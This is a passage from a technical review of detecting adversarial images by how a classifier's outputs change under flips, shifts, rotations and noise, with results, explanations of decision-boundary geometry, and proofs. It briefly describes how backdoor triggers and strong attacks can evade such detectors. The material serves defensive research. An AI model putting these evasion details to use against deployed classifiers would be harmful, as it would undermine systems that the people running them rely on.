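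The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Bahat and colleagues used a flip and compared all the class probabilities, while Kalita and Singh used six transformations other than flips and a score based on labels and the highest probability. The difference in scores is unlikely to be the main reason. Kalita and Singh also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares all the class probabilities, on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, and it did not beat the highest class probability either.

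The classifiers probably matter more. Training the whole network instead of its last layer reduced the deficit from 0.057 to 0.016, though the set of networks and datasets also changed. On STL-10, the one dataset the two studies share, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.81 on Bahat and colleagues' ordinary classifier and 0.95 on Kalita and Singh's networks, which left less room for a second signal to improve the result.

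Flips and shifts helped Kalita and Singh when they averaged the outputs instead of measuring how much the outputs differed. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the confidence of the averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original prediction. An operator who can run extra passes would therefore do better to average their outputs when looking for ordinary mistakes.

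### Noisy and damaged images

Consistency beats confidence when random noise makes a network overconfident. Kalita and Singh again tested how well each score tells correct predictions from wrong ones, this time on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Averaged over all the damage, consistency had an AUROC of 0.828 and the highest class probability had 0.835. On the four kinds of noise, consistency's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's, but on blurred images it was about 0.04 lower.

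Blurring was the most useful single transformation for noisy images. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. The networks' average confidence on noisy images exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, which left much room for improvement.

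The gain largely disappears on kinds of noise that the system was not trained on. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much the consistency scores raised its AUROC on noisy images.

| Labelled images used to train the combined model | Gain on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
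| Other damage, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

Adding consistency lowered the AUROC on blurred images by 0.046 when the training data had no blur. These results concern ordinary damage, but trained attack detectors face the same problem with attacks missing from their training data.

Noisy images also cause false alarms in attack detection. Blurring can change a model's prediction by removing sensor noise, and this change looks much like the one caused by removing an attacker's pattern.

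### Images unlike the training data

A classifier has no correct label for an image that belongs to none of its classes, but it still outputs one. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, might label a house number as a truck or a cat. Kalita and Singh tested whether such predictions are unstable, using 1,000 images of house numbers from SVHN and 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, whose objects look more like those in CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for telling these images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

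| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency, six transformations | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Embedding displacement | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |

The model's output changes more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones, so a variation-based detector will flag many of them. But using the model's confidence detects them at least as well and needs only one pass. The scores also rank very differently than they do against PGD. Embedding displacement, the best score against PGD at the two smaller budgets, is the worst on house numbers. Noise alone is the best on house numbers, though it was below chance on PGD images at 4/255 and 8/255. Kalita and Singh had not predicted the noise result, so it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

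TriScore is mainly meant to find unfamiliar images. It combines the flip-and-crop comparison with two other scores. The first, energy, summarises the size of all the logits. The second estimates how near the image is to a decision boundary by dividing the margin between the top classes by how quickly that margin changes with the embedding.

TriScore measures each of the three scores in standard deviations from its mean on clean images, then gives more weight to any score that is unusually high for a clean image. Suppose the scores for energy, boundary and transformation are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, and they exceed their cutoffs by 0, 0.5 and 2.5. TriScore divides these excesses by 0.6 and applies softmax, which gives weights of about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.95. The combined score is 2.9, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary average, so one high score can flag an image even when the other two look normal.

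On unfamiliar images, the flip-and-crop comparison alone had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the highest class probability. The full TriScore reached 0.83, but seven of the 15 detectors that Gursoy and Mansard compared it with did better. Against the ten attacks, TriScore reached 0.658 and had the highest average of all 16 detectors on each network.

Stability under transformation may not have contributed much to that result. Energy and the boundary score together had an AUROC of 0.640 against the attacks, and adding the flip-and-crop score with equal weight lowered this to 0.619. The variable weights raised it to 0.658, but the comparison doesn't include those weights without the flip-and-crop score, so it is unclear whether that score helps.

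### Predictions that are wrong but stable

A network's wrong predictions can stay the same under small transformations. Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks gave 91% to 93% of transformed retinal scans the same label as the originals, although they classified only 62% to 65% of the original scans correctly. The unchanged rotated copies mentioned earlier inflate the share of labels that stayed the same, but they don't explain why so many wrong predictions did.

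Part of the cause is a mismatch between the training and test data. Scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training data and a quarter of the test data. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other predictions. Adjusting the logits of all the tested networks for the true class frequencies raised average recognition of drusen from 14% to 53%.

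Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect deliberately on CIFAR-10. They removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats before training a new final layer. The share of bird and cat images that the network classified correctly fell from 77% to 9%, but the share of transformed copies that kept their label fell only from 87% to 82%. A network trained on very few images of a class can therefore give an image of that class the same wrong label after it is transformed.

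A backdoor attack can produce stable errors. The attacker tampers with the training so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a small trigger, such as a yellow square, appears in the image. If the trigger dominates the prediction, a shift that leaves the square visible should not change the label. The image would then get a lower variation score than many clean images, and a detector that flags high scores would miss it. To catch it, the detector would have to flag unusually stable predictions.

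That rule depends on the transformation leaving the trigger intact. Cropping out the corner that holds the yellow square would restore the original label and produce a high variation score instead. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure whether to look for high scores or low ones.

A similar reversal, known as false stability, appears in work on CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to place matching images and texts close together in one embedding space. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

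Test-time counterattack, a 2025 defence, relies on adversarial images being too stable. According to *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), the defence adds random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to the embedding's length. If it moves by less than a set amount, 0.2 in the paper's tests, the defence searches for a change to the image that pushes the embedding as far as possible from its current position, to get it out of the region where the attacker put it.

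In Su and Balogh's tests on 13 datasets, this defence raised CLIP's average accuracy on PGD images from 0.1% to 19.7%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 62.6% to 58.7%. These figures measure the whole defence, not how well low movement identifies an attack. Still, using low movement as a sign of attack is consistent with Kalita and Singh's finding that, in ordinary classifiers, mild noise disturbed strongly attacked images less than clean ones.

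### Direction instead of size

Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, uses the direction in which CLIP's embedding moves. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and calculates the difference between the original embedding and each copy's embedding. It then averages these differences and measures each one's cosine similarity to the average. The mean of the five similarities is high if all the transformations move the embedding in much the same direction.

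A small example with three transformations and two-dimensional embeddings shows what this adds. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Differences | Average length | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) | 1 | 0.97 |

A score based on the direction in which transformations move the embedding can separate these images, even though a score based on distance can't. The idea is that an attack pushes the embedding one way and every transformation undoes part of that push, while transformations of a clean image have no common push to undo. Su and Balogh report that this method separates clean from attacked images with an AUROC of nearly 1 on every dataset they examined.

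The differences are partly related even for clean images, however. Five unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, giving an agreement of about 1/√5, or 0.45. ATAC needs a threshold of 0.85, and thresholds of 0.7 or lower ruined accuracy on clean images, so many clean images must score above 0.7. The four rotations may move the embedding in similar directions because they change the picture in similar ways.

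ATAC corrects the embedding using the average difference when the agreement exceeds the threshold. This raised CLIP's average accuracy over the 13 datasets to 80.9% on PGD images with a budget of 4/255, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 percentage points. The published formulas don't match the explanation of why this works. They subtract each copy's embedding from the original, average the differences and add a multiple of that average to the original, which moves it further from the copies. If the copies partly undo the attack, the correction should move the embedding towards them. Either the formulas contain a sign error or the method works for a different reason.

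The choice of transformation also matters. In a smaller test on five datasets, accuracy on attacked images averaged 76.6% with the standard flip and rotations, but only 2.7% with five random colour changes.

Some of ATAC's results on attacked images look implausibly high. On CIFAR-100, it labels 86.3% of attacked images correctly, while CLIP labels only 57.1% of clean images correctly. Su and Balogh attribute this to untargeted PGD, which uses the correct label to set the direction of its push, so the push carries information about that label. Reversing the push can lead to the correct class even when CLIP would have misclassified the clean image.

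Su and Balogh tested ATAC against different versions of the PGD attack. Average accuracy over six datasets was 81.4% against the standard attack, 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as the label changed, and 35.4% when PGD aimed at a particular wrong class. They don't give separate detection figures for these attacks, so the lower accuracy could mean that the differences no longer pointed in the same direction, or that they did but the direction didn't lead back to the correct class.

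## Proposed explanations of the gap

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why rotating, flipping or shifting an image changes a model's output more when the image is adversarial than when it is clean. The attack may fit its changes to exact pixel positions, it may stop just past the decision boundary, the boundary may curve sharply around adversarial images, or the attack may rely on patterns that the transformations destroy. More than one explanation could be true, and they often predict the same result.

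### Changes fitted to exact positions

In the simplest explanation, from Tian and colleagues, an attack puts its changes where they affect the prediction most, and a rotation or shift moves them elsewhere. They write that the transformation could "change the shape of the decision boundary", so that the attack's changes no longer push the image across it.

That description makes sense if the transformation counts as part of the classifier. Running F on t(x) is then the same as running a second classifier, "transform, then apply F", on x. The two classifiers usually agree on clean images because both label most of them correctly. The attacker fitted the adversarial image only to F, so the second classifier may label it differently.

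A shift moves the picture and the attacker's changes together, so it changes only their position relative to the network's downsampling steps. This explanation therefore relies on the classifier not being invariant to shifts.

To test the idea, Tian and colleagues made adversarial images at three confidence levels and rotated them by increasing angles. They measured how often clean images kept the correct label and how often adversarial images kept the attacker's target label. Both rates fell from 100% as the angle grew, but the adversarial rate fell much faster, especially at the lowest confidence level (κ = 0). FGSM and its iterated version gave similar curves.

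The curves suggest that rotation weakens the attack gradually. If rotation cancelled the adversarial changes outright, images at confidence κ = 40 would lose the target label at the same angle as images at κ = 0. Suppose the correct class's logit led the target's by m before the attack and trails it by κ afterwards, so the attack has moved the difference between them by m + κ. If a transformation removes a share ρ of that movement and does nothing else, the correct class regains the lead once ρ exceeds κ/(m + κ). For m = 10, any loss is enough at κ = 0, but the transformation has to remove 67% of the movement at κ = 20 and 80% at κ = 40.

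Misalignment can't explain why transformations that leave every pixel in place also work. Gamma correction only changes brightness, yet it did almost as well as a flip in Bahat and colleagues' tests. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared several such changes, including colour rounding, two kinds of compression and random noise. Their attacks had reduced accuracy to 0%, and each change, at its best strength, brought it back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Accuracy varied with the L2 size of the change in much the same way for each type, so they concluded that size mattered more than type.

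Attacks tuned to make the smallest possible changes to an image are weak and fail under almost any disturbance. The type of disturbance matters more against stronger attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, rotation detected far more images made with the basic iterative method (BIM) than colour rounding did, so moving pixels may have an added benefit against strong attacks.

### Stopping just past the boundary

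Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, so a small disturbance may be enough to restore the original label. If this were the whole explanation, images misclassified with higher confidence would be harder to detect, but Bahat and colleagues' flip test detected them just as easily.

But the higher confidence hardly increased the size of the attacker's changes. An image can be far past the decision boundary in logits and still be very close to it in pixels. The result therefore counts against small logit margins as an explanation, but not against short pixel distances.

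Other evidence supports the version based on pixel distance. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked one ImageNet photo at increasing strengths, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to each result, and recorded 100 predictions at each noise level. When the adversarial image was 0.006 from the original, adding noise moved the prediction from the wrong class to the correct one, and then to unrelated classes. They call the range of noise that restores the correct class the recovery window. Stronger attacks narrowed the window until it disappeared, although the attacker's changes were still invisible. They tested only one photo, but Kalita and Singh saw the same trend across many images when they used noise alone to detect PGD.

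Clean images are also close to a boundary, which is a problem for this explanation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change that altered a clean image's label, then the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly. Their figures imply that the nearest boundary was within an L2 distance of 0.1 for 46 of the images and within 0.25 for 98, and that 89 of the 100 had a boundary within 0.25 in ten perpendicular directions.

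Distance to the nearest boundary can't by itself explain why a shift changes the model's output for adversarial images but not for natural ones. The amount of space around an image that belongs to another class also matters.

### Responses to random noise

Two detectors from 2019 use random noise to sample that space. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reports that adversarial images lie in cone-like regions, in very specific directions from the clean originals. Outside the cone, the classifier tends to give the original label. Noise points in a random direction, so it is more likely to push the image out of the cone than further along it.

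Their detector measures how noise changes the difference between two classes' logits, which is their log-odds. In the earlier toy example, the adversarial cat photo has logits of 2.4 for cat and 3.6 for dog, so cat is 1.2 behind. If noisy copies average 3.3 for cat and 2.9 for dog, cat is 0.4 ahead, a change of 1.6. On the clean photo, noise might reduce cat's lead from 1.5 to 1.2, a change of 0.3. A large change towards one class therefore suggests an attack, and that class is a good guess for the correct label.

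*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) combines two tests. The first adds random noise, which should not change the label of a clean image, according to *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The second runs a gradient attack on the incoming image. According to *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024), the image is probably clean if its label changes after a few steps, and probably adversarial if it does not.

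The second test, though counterintuitive, follows from how easily attackers can fool a classifier. Almost every clean image has an adversarial image nearby, so a gradient attack needs few steps to move it out of the correct class. An adversarial image just past the boundary would also leave its class in few steps, but it would probably fail the noise test. One pushed far enough past the boundary to withstand noise takes more steps to leave the wrong class.

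By this account, a model's output on a clean image is stable under random changes to the image but not under carefully chosen ones. Curvature may explain how both can be true of the same image.

### Curvature around adversarial images

If the boundary near a clean image bends away from it, the wrong class comes close in a few directions but fills only a small part of the space around the image. An adversarial image just inside the wrong class's region would then have the correct class on most sides, so most disturbances would move it back into the correct class.

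Bell and colleagues measured this with persistence, the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70% of an image's noisy copies keep the label. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about 1.9 times the image's distance to it, on either side. The table shows average persistence for some of their networks. Regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps a network simple.

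| Network | Images | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | MNIST | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | MNIST | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | MNIST | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | MNIST | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

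Adversarial images are far less persistent than clean ones in the larger networks, but the gap reverses in the one-layer networks. Bell and colleagues explain that attacks on these simple networks need such large changes that the result is often more stable than a natural image. The reversal also fits the curvature explanation, since a one-layer network has nearly flat decision boundaries. The ImageNet figures come only from photos of goldfinches, so they may not hold for other classes.

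Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photo to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply at the decision boundary and stayed low on the adversarial side. Near a flat boundary, it would be about the same at equal distances on either side, so they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the clean image's class.

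Adding noise to the adversarial goldfinch quickly made "indigo bunting" a less common prediction, and "goldfinch" returned for a short range of noise levels before other classes replaced it. In some other cases, the correct class never became the most common prediction, but detection can still work in those cases.

Even slight curvature in the boundary can have a large effect because an image has so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. Noise with standard deviation σ moves it about σ towards or away from the boundary, but about σ√n, or 55σ, sideways. Sideways movement matters only if the boundary is curved. If the average curvature is H, it brings an adversarial image closer to leaving the wrong class by about ½σ²(n − 1)H. For σ = 0.01 and H = 1 (the curvature of a sphere of radius 1), that is 0.15, so an image 0.1 past the boundary would usually lose its wrong label. With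 a flat boundary, the noise towards it would have to be ten times its standard deviation to have the same effect.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly on 50 images. The boundary between a clean image and an adversarial one was more curved than the boundary between two clean images. In ordinary networks, it also tended to bend away from the clean image, as Bell and colleagues had inferred. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in the training data, made this boundary flatter.

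But in the same study, Paiton and colleagues argue against a version of the explanation that they attribute to Hu and colleagues, in which adversarial images sit in sharp protrusions of the boundary. They found instead that the boundary stays close to clean images throughout large, continuous regions, and that its distance grows smoothly as they add directions. They didn't test any transformations, but they also found less curvature in random directions than in adversarial ones, which makes it less certain that an ordinary shift or flip would meet a strongly curved boundary.

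Tian, Zhou and colleagues base their sensitivity inconsistency detector on a related argument. They reason that adversarial images lie near highly curved parts of the decision boundary, where a second classifier with a slightly different boundary can label them differently.

### The Hessian measurements

Dziedzic and Krishnan offer another kind of evidence for curvature, based on how fast the output changes around an image. For a small change of length δ, they bound the change in a class's probability by

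δ · M₁ + ½ · δ² · M₂ + smaller terms.

M₁ is the length of the gradient, which measures how fast the probability changes with the pixels. M₂ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how quickly the gradient can change. If δ = 0.1 and M₁ = 1, raising M₂ from 10 to 100 raises the first two terms from 0.15 to 0.60, which allows a much larger change in the output.

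On average, the eigenvalues were about ten times larger around adversarial images than around clean ones. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that predictions on adversarial images are less stable, and that noise can therefore easily change them.

This is weaker evidence for a curved boundary than it seems. ResNets normally use units that output either their input or zero, which makes the logits linear in the pixels within each small region. The logits' second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and nearly all the curvature comes from softmax. For two classes and the usual training loss, softmax contributes a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 when the classes are tied and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. An adversarial image that stops near a tie could therefore have eigenvalues 25 times larger than those of a confidently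 classified clean image, even if the boundary were flat. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by using smooth units and measuring the boundary itself.

The gradient measurements also seem to depend on how close the image is to a tie between classes. Dziedzic and Krishnan calculated the gradient for each of the ten classes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The correct class had the smallest gradient for 99% of clean images. After a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, the wrong class chosen by the network had the smallest gradient for only 1% of images. Raising κ made the gradient for the wrong class smaller.

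Both measures also describe the model's behaviour only very close to an image, while a shift moves the image much further. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-pixel shift moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 2.8, nearly ten times the average size of the Carlini-Wagner changes in one of Huang and colleagues' tests. First and second derivatives give little information about the output at that distance.

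*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* assumes nearly the opposite, that adversarial images show "local linearity" and clean ones do not. Local linearity means that the gradient stays consistent as the image changes, and the paper's detector tests for it. The two findings may apply to different attacks. PGD often continues well past the decision boundary, into a region where the network is confident and its output changes slowly, while a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops where the output changes fastest. If so, high curvature is a feature of some attacks, not of adversarial images in general.

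### Patterns that transformations destroy

The explanations so far concern where an adversarial image lies, but another concerns what the attacker adds to it. Bell and colleagues credit Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with showing that adversarial images can come from features that help classification but that small changes can overturn. These could be faint textures that are more common in photos of dogs than of cats. People don't notice them, but a network uses them because they improve its accuracy.

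If transformations weaken these brittle features more than sturdy ones, such as the outline of an animal, that would explain the gap. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 6 on a clean photo, with 4 from sturdy features and 2 from brittle ones. An attacker can't change the outline invisibly, so the attack changes only the brittle part, from +2 to −5. The dog logit is now higher by 1. A transformation that halves the brittle part changes the difference between the logits by 1 on the clean photo, from 6 to 5. On the adversarial photo it changes the difference by 2.5, from −1 to 1.5, which restores the correct label.

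A stronger attack might change the brittle part to −12, so that dog leads by 8. The same transformation then reduces the lead to 2. The logit difference changes by 6, more than before, but the label stays the same and the probability of dog falls only from 0.9997 to 0.88. This could help explain why Kalita and Singh's embedding score held up better against larger PGD budgets than their score based on labels and probabilities.

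This idea explains why the correct label returns better than the others do, because the robust evidence for that label was there all along. In an illustration from Tian and colleagues, the network misread adversarial versions of ten handwritten digits but read all ten correctly after a transformation. An illustration can't establish how often this happens, and Bell and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always happen.

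This explanation leaves open why a flip or a shift should destroy brittle features. A feature is brittle, in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, if a small, deliberate change can overturn it. A texture typical of dogs could be brittle and still look typical of dogs when flipped. If the brittle features were mostly fine detail, filters that remove fine detail should work best, but in Liu and colleagues' tests they were among the worst against BIM. Liao and colleagues' transfer results also fit the explanation poorly, because they suggest that at least some patterns in PGD images have the same effect on networks trained on transformed images.

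### Why training on flipped images doesn't remove the gap

Bahat and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with flipped images and another without them, and found "no meaningful difference" in how well their detector worked, though they don't give the figures. The comparison matters because most image classifiers train on augmented data, which includes flipped and shifted copies of the training images. This training could teach a classifier to give an image and its mirror image the same output, which would leave a flip-based detector with nothing to measure.

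Their explanation is that augmentation teaches the network the correct label for each copy, but not that the two copies show the same image. For an image x with label y, the training loss includes J(x, y) and J(t(x), y), but no term that compares F(x) with F(t(x)). The network can lower both terms by learning separately what cats facing left and cats facing right look like. If it succeeds, its outputs for the two copies are similar only because it gives both the right label.

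Neither an adversarial image nor its mirror image is in the training data, so augmentation does not train the network to give the same wrong answer for both. This explanation would not apply to training that directly penalised the distance between F(x) and F(t(x)).

The argument is sound but incomplete, because it implies that augmentation should help the detector. Training on shifted copies made clean predictions much more consistent in Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, and training on flipped copies should similarly lower the flip scores of clean images. If adversarial scores stayed the same, the gap would grow. Bahat and colleagues found no improvement, perhaps because the detector was already close to its limit or because adversarial scores fell as well. They suggest that the detector's performance doesn't depend on augmentation at all, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two classifiers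 and one transformation.

The result is also mild evidence against the simplest version of the brittle-feature explanation. Under that version, a network trained on flipped photos should learn the mirrored form of each useful texture, so a mirrored attack pattern should keep more of its effect and the gap should shrink. However, the gap would not shrink if the network learned separate detectors for the two orientations and the attack pattern affected only one of them.

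### Experiments that would separate them

Transforming the picture and the attacker's changes separately would show whether exact positions matter. Let x be a clean image, p the attacker's changes and t a cyclic shift by a few whole pixels. An experimenter could compare three inputs:

| Input | Changes line up with the picture | Changes are in their original positions |
|---|---|---|
| t(x + p) | Yes | No |
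| t(x) + p | No | Yes |
| x + t(p) | No | No |

The wrong label should persist most often in the second row if the attack depends on fixed positions in the network, in the first row if it depends on how the changes fit the picture, and about equally in all three if p is a pattern that suggests the wrong class wherever it appears. Adding p to unrelated photos would further test this last explanation, because a general pattern should raise the target's logit on those too.

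Noise with the same L2 norm as the pixel change caused by the shift would be a useful control. If only closeness to the boundary matters, the noise and the shift should have similar effects. If position matters, a shift equal to the network's total downsampling factor should change the output much less than a one-pixel shift, even though the larger shift usually changes the pixels more.

Telling the effect of closeness to the boundary from that of its curvature requires comparing images at equal distances on either side. Bell and colleagues' line from the goldfinch to its adversarial version passes through such points, but they tested them only with noise. Repeating the comparison with flips and shifts would measure the effect that variation-based detectors use. Comparing logits instead of probabilities would keep softmax from exaggerating the changes near a tie. If the boundary is flat,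 the average displacement should be about equal on both sides, but if it is curved, a smaller disturbance should be enough to change the label on the adversarial side. The difference should then be smaller in an adversarially trained network, whose boundary is flatter.

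## What has been proved and what has not

In many tests, adversarial images get higher variation scores than clean ones. To prove that a detector with threshold τ always works, someone would have to show two things:

- every adversarial image within the attack budget has a variation score above τ
- all but a small, stated share of clean images have a score of τ or less

Either statement is easy to satisfy alone, because a negative threshold flags every image and a very high one flags none. It is hard to find one threshold that satisfies both. The guarantee must also cover every image an attacker could make within the budget, but published tests cover only the images that particular attacks produce.

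### A classifier with no gap

No such guarantee can hold for all classifiers. Let h be the horizontal flip and F any classifier. Define a new classifier that averages F's probabilities for an image and its mirror image:

G(x) = (F(x) + F(h(x))) / 2.

Flipping an image twice restores it, so

G(h(x)) = (F(h(x)) + F(x)) / 2 = G(x).

G gives an image and its mirror image the same output, so every flip score is zero and a detector that uses these scores has an AUROC of 0.5.

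An attacker can still fool G. If F uses the earlier weighted sum of pixel values and the weights are mirror-symmetric, F gives an image and its mirror image the same output, so G is the same as F and just as easy to fool. For a deep network, G is two copies of F with an averaging step at the end, and gradient attacks work on it as usual.

The same construction works for any set of transformations that eventually restores the original image, such as the four quarter-turns or the 50,176 cyclic shifts of a 224 by 224 image. It isn't exact for a 10-degree rotation, which cuts off the corners.

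Even if a guarantee excluded perfectly invariant classifiers, nearly invariant ones could still give every image a low score. Mixing a little of F back into the invariant classifier G gives (1 − λ)G + λF. For any image, this mixture's L1 flip score is λ times F's score, so it is at most 2λ, or 0.02 when λ = 0.01. Clean scores shrink by the same factor, so a threshold set on clean images might still work. A useful theorem would therefore have to compare adversarial scores with clean ones and assume something about where the classifier fails to be invariant.

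An operator who can see inside G could compare F(x) with F(h(x)) instead. This comparison might detect an attack that fools F on only one of the two images, but an attacker can also look for a change that fools F on both.

### Invariance and random preprocessing

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about defences that transform each image at random and classify only the transformed version. If the transformation never changes the classifier's prediction, it gives no protection.

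The proof uses images with a single pixel value x. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier chooses the class by the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the data and blurs it. A classifier retrained on noisy data learns to subtract the shift, and a majority vote over many noisy copies then cancels the randomness.

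The table applies their formulas to ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct after attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues use the third column as their measure of robustness. They prove that, in this setting, the defence adds strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant to the noise. When measured by the last column, the defence never helps in this example, because the noise causes more mistakes than it prevents.

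The result applies only partly to detectors. A detector that measures how much the output changes would benefit if training made the classifier invariant on clean images but not on adversarial ones.

### When a transformation can change the label

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that holds for every classifier, image and transformation. Let γ be the margin before the transformation, w the winning class and Δ the displacement of the logits. If the label changes to class j, then j has made up a deficit of at least γ, so

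γ ≤ Δ_j − Δ_w ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_w|.

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between them is (a − b)². Applying this to the two logit changes gives

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the L2 norm of the whole displacement. If the margin is larger than √2 times the displacement norm, the label can't change.

Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 0), so the margin is 2.

| Displacement | √2 × norm | New logits | Label |
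|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.7, 0) | 1.30 | 4.4, 3.7, 0 | Same |
| (−1.2, 1.0, 0) | 2.21 | 3.8, 4.0, 0 | Changed |
| (1.2, −1.0, 0) | 2.21 | 6.2, 2.0, 0 | Same |

The inequality rules out a label change in the first row. It allows one in the other two rows, but only the displacement in the second row favours the runner-up. The factor √2 can't be smaller, because √2 times the length of the displacement (−1, 1, 0) is exactly 2, and that displacement leaves the top two classes tied.

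A label change also guarantees a minimum variation score. If the top two probabilities were p and q before the transformation, the drop in the old top class's probability and the rise in the new one's must add up to at least p − q, so the L1 score is at least p − q. An adversarial image with top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would score at least 0.98 if its label changed. There is no proof, however, that adversarial images change label when transformed.

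### A certificate that the label won't change

The inequality requires the displacement, which is known only after running the classifier on the transformed copy. Kalita and Singh avoid this with conformal prediction, a method that uses a sample of past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate.

The operator applies all the transformations to each of n unlabelled calibration images and records R for each image, √2 times its largest displacement norm. For an error rate β, the threshold is the m-th smallest value of R, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, that is the 951st smallest. The operator then certifies a new image, without transforming it, if its margin exceeds the threshold.

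A certified image can change its label only if its R is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values. The probability that an image gets a certificate and then changes its label is therefore at most 5%.

Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs with six mild transformations. At β = 0.05, the worst run had an error rate of 0.3%, and the certificate covered 23% of images on average. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The classifier correctly classified 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. The certificate covered less than 1% of artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images.

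An adversarial image can still receive a certificate. The 5% limit applies only to images from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an attacker's images. An attacker can also raise the margin directly, for example with a successful Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20, which leaves a margin of at least 20 and lets the image pass any threshold below 20. Even a correct certificate may only mean that the wrong label is stable. For the averaged classifier under the flip, every displacement is zero, so the certificate covers every image with a positive margin, including adversarial ones.

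### When stability adds no information

Suppose two clean images have identical logits, but the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. Checking stability can help find the mistake only if the transformations change their logits differently. Kalita and Singh prove that if these changes are independent of correctness once the original logits are known, adding their stability measures to the logits can't raise the best achievable AUROC for finding mistakes.

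As reported earlier, displacement had an average AUROC of 0.515 among clean images with similar margins, which is consistent with this condition. Displacement did better than chance in only 37 of 84 runs. Adding displacement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

This supports the condition but does not prove it. The test held only the margin fixed, not all the logits. It also used only the size of the displacement and ignored its direction, which determines which class gains.

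It also concerns mistakes on clean images. For attack detection, the question is whether the model's output can change differently under rotation, flip and shift for a clean image and an adversarial one with the same logits. Kalita and Singh expect that it can, because an attack has distorted the adversarial image's logits. If so, a stability score could add information beyond the logits, but that wouldn't prove that it does, or that the output changes more for the adversarial image.

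### Adversarial regions of tiny volume

The closest result to a theorem about the gap concerns random noise. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in some simplified models, adversarial images fill only a tiny share of the space around a clean image.

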